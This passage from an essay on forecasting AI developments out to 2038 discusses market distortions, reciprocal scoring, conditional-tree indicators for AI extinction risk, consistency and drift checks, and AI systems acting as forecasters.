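No market longer than about 18 months had finished under these policies by February 2026, so Maresca simulated longer ones with language models as traders. Prices were only 0.72 percentage points less accurate when the event was two years away than when it was four days away. Page and Clemen had found a much larger loss in real markets, of 4.7 to 10.9 points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in the simulation. It also raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the two-year market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% for events four days away.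 The result is encouraging, but language models trade more rationally than people, and the simulation covered only a sixth of the time left until 2038.

A transformative event could change how useful money is, which would distort the market price in a way that interest can't fix. Suppose everyone sees a 50% chance that AI will be doing nearly all work by 2038, and expects a dollar to be half as useful in that world because goods will be cheap. A winning bet on the event would then pay out in less useful dollars than a winning bet against it, so the price would settle at 33 cents, 17 points below the probability everyone believes. Traders who feared losing their jobs might instead value a dollar twice as highly in that world, and the price would settle at 67 cents. Interest is paid in the same dollars, so it changes neither result. The problem is much smaller for a question about a benchmark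 or a mathematical proof, which would have little effect on the value of money.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal scoring* scores people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, so it doesn't need the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with good records into two separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organisers can pay as soon as both teams have answered. Panel resolution, which LEAP uses for some questions, also relies on people's judgement, but it has to wait for the resolution date.

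A forecaster who expects the other team to study the question carefully can best predict that team's answer by doing the same. But if three people are paid only when their estimates of pandemic deaths over the next century match, they could all write zero without doing any research and collect the money. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy fails if everyone knows that one of the three always does the research, because the others then have to work out what that person will find.

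An experiment in June 2021 tested reciprocal scoring on questions that events would settle by the end of the month. After exclusions, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One randomly chosen group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, a second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that the prizes would go to people drawn at random. Compared with the third group's average score, the median score was 0.53 standard deviations better in the first group, 0.52 better in the second and 0.34 better in the third, where a few huge errors made the average worse. By this measure, reciprocal scoring motivated people about as well as real outcomes did. It did slightly worse on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates.

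The method also gives forecasters a reason to ignore information the other team won't have seen, such as a revealing article in an obscure language. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

A mistake that both teams share is much harder to deal with. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made such a mistake when they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold. Under reciprocal scoring, a superforecaster who privately believed the chance was 30% would have had a reason to submit a figure close to 2%. Shared mistakes are more likely in forecasts for 2038 than in forecasts of next month's oil price, and the 2021 experiment didn't test for them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for long-range scenarios but acknowledges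 that the gains may not extend beyond one to five years.

### Early indicators

Another approach is to look for near-term events that should change the long-range forecast, whether they happen or not. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues did this in *Conditional Trees* (2024) for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their forecast.

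McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate each question's *value of information*, expressed as the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that learning the question's outcome should remove on average. The value is high only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a good deal.

| Question | Value to superforecasters |
|---|---|
| Will AI kill over a million people by 2050, with little effective response? | 6.34% |
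| Will AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030? | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years before 2030? | 1.68% |
| Will there be human–machine intelligence parity before 2040? | 0.14% |
| Will AI buy over $1 million of goods a year on its own by 2030? | 0.02% |

These superforecasters would learn almost nothing about extinction from the answer to the parity question, the long-running one from Metaculus. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting sites. The parity question could still be useful for 2038. Someone who wants to know about AI's abilities rather than extinction would have to repeat the exercise with a different final question, and might well rank parity near the top.

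The superforecasters also considered combinations of events. One combination was that specialists conclude by 2030 that pathogens capable of causing extinction will soon be cheap and practical to make, and that AI then kills over a million people by 2050. They gave this pair a 2.82% chance. Their forecast of extinction was 0.94%, and their answers imply that the pair would come first in 18.6% of the cases where extinction follows. Bayes' rule gives the new forecast:

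18.6% × 0.94% ÷ 2.82% = 6.2%.

If both events occur, the forecast rises to 6.6 times its earlier value, because the pair is 6.6 times as likely in futures that end in extinction as it is overall. If the pair doesn't occur, the forecast falls only to 0.79%, because most people already expected it not to.

These numbers come from very few people. The high value in the table's second row comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their forecast of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, if it happened. The group's average forecast of extinction also rose from 0.25% to 0.94% within about a year, largely because two members changed their minds. And people may not react to an event as they now say they will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030. Metaculus has opened four of the indicators to its users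 and also asks them how likely extinction is if each event does or doesn't happen.

The interviews and question-writing took a lot of work, which limits who can use the method. Indicators also can't settle the original question, because a forecaster can correctly predict every event up to 2030 and still misjudge what those events mean for 2038.

### Consistency and drift

Some errors are visible immediately because the forecasts contradict each other. The Metaculus forecasts mentioned earlier, 91% for 2035 and 90% for 2040, are an example. If those had been market prices, a trader could have bet against 2035 for 9 cents and on 2040 for 90 cents. At least one bet would have to win, so the trader would have paid 99 cents for a guaranteed dollar, though possibly not until 2040.

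Indicators make further checks possible. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI by the end of 2038 a 40% chance, and expects to raise this to 67% if some indicator appears by 2028 and to lower it to 18% if it doesn't. If the indicator has a 45% chance, the numbers fit:

0.45 × 67% + 0.55 × 18% = 40%.

If the forecaster would go down only to 30%, the average is 47%, and at least one of the numbers has to change. McCaslin and colleagues built a simpler version of this test into their survey. The chance of extinction can't be smaller than the chance that the indicator event happens and extinction follows, and anyone whose answers broke this rule had to review them. Passing such tests is little evidence that a forecast is accurate, since someone who answers 1% to every question would also pass.

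The same averaging rule applies over time, so a forecaster's revisions should average out at zero. Suppose the 40% comes from a constant yearly chance of about 4.2%. Each year without human-level AI leaves less time for it to arrive, so the forecast should fall to about 37% after the first year and keep falling. These declines are balanced by the small chance each year that human-level AI arrives and the forecast jumps to 100%. An excellent forecaster could therefore make eleven downward revisions in a row, so a drift check has to consider the size of the revisions as well as their direction.

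Forecasts can also move too much. If a forecast of 40% is well founded, the squares of all its changes until the question resolves should add up, on average, to

0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24.

If a forecaster goes from 40% to 60% and back three times, the squares of the six changes add up to 6 × 0.2² = 0.24. That is as much movement as would be expected by the time the question is resolved, yet the forecast is back at 40%. One such case could be bad luck, but the same pattern across many unrelated questions would show that the forecaster overreacts to news. Someone who never revises a forecast passes both tests on movement for years, which is a reason to combine the tests with indicators.

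### AI systems as forecasters

Checks like these require many forecasts from the same source, and AI systems can now supply them cheaply. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, mid-2026) describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system sent out several agents to search the web, and after five minutes, for $8, it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. A competitor, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. At that price, asking one question every month until the end of 2038 would cost less than $1,200. The three answers agree, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because all three could rely on much the same published material and make the same mistake.

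In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI system came third. When Astral Codex Ten compared these results with the summer tournament, which was still under way, two people and two AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, but Preseen's system had dropped to 40th. Because so much luck is involved, Astral Codex Ten considers the best people and the best systems too close to separate, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. It also estimated a score of about 31 for specialised systems, against 36 for the top professionals, by extrapolating Metaculus' trend for ordinary models and adding nine months of progress. Several people in the field said this estimate underrates the specialised systems.

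The Cup's questions are about events such as the next election in Nepal and have answers within a season. A system can do well on them by reading the news faster and more thoroughly than people do, but no news report from 2026 describes what will happen in 2038. When the author asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He didn't accept the answers, partly because AI experts have sometimes forecast AI better than superforecasters have. He admits this looks bad, since he expects other people to be too stubborn to trust such systems.

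Researchers could test an AI system sooner by using past events, but hindsight can distort the results. In 2026, they could ask it to forecast from the standpoint of 2014 and immediately score its forecasts for the next twelve years. But a current model's training data covers those years, so it may reproduce the answer from that data while appearing to reason its way there. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't prevent this. Blocking recent web pages doesn't remove information learned in training, and even an old page may contain later edits. Hindsight can also affect the questions, because whoever writes them today knows which developments of 2014 turned out to matter.

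A clean test needs a model trained only on text from before the starting date. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, could be tested this way on events up to late 2026, but that covers less than four years, and GPT-4 is far weaker than the models people now use to forecast. A twelve-year test would require training a new model only on text written before 2015, which would leave out much of the text that makes current models good at forecasting.
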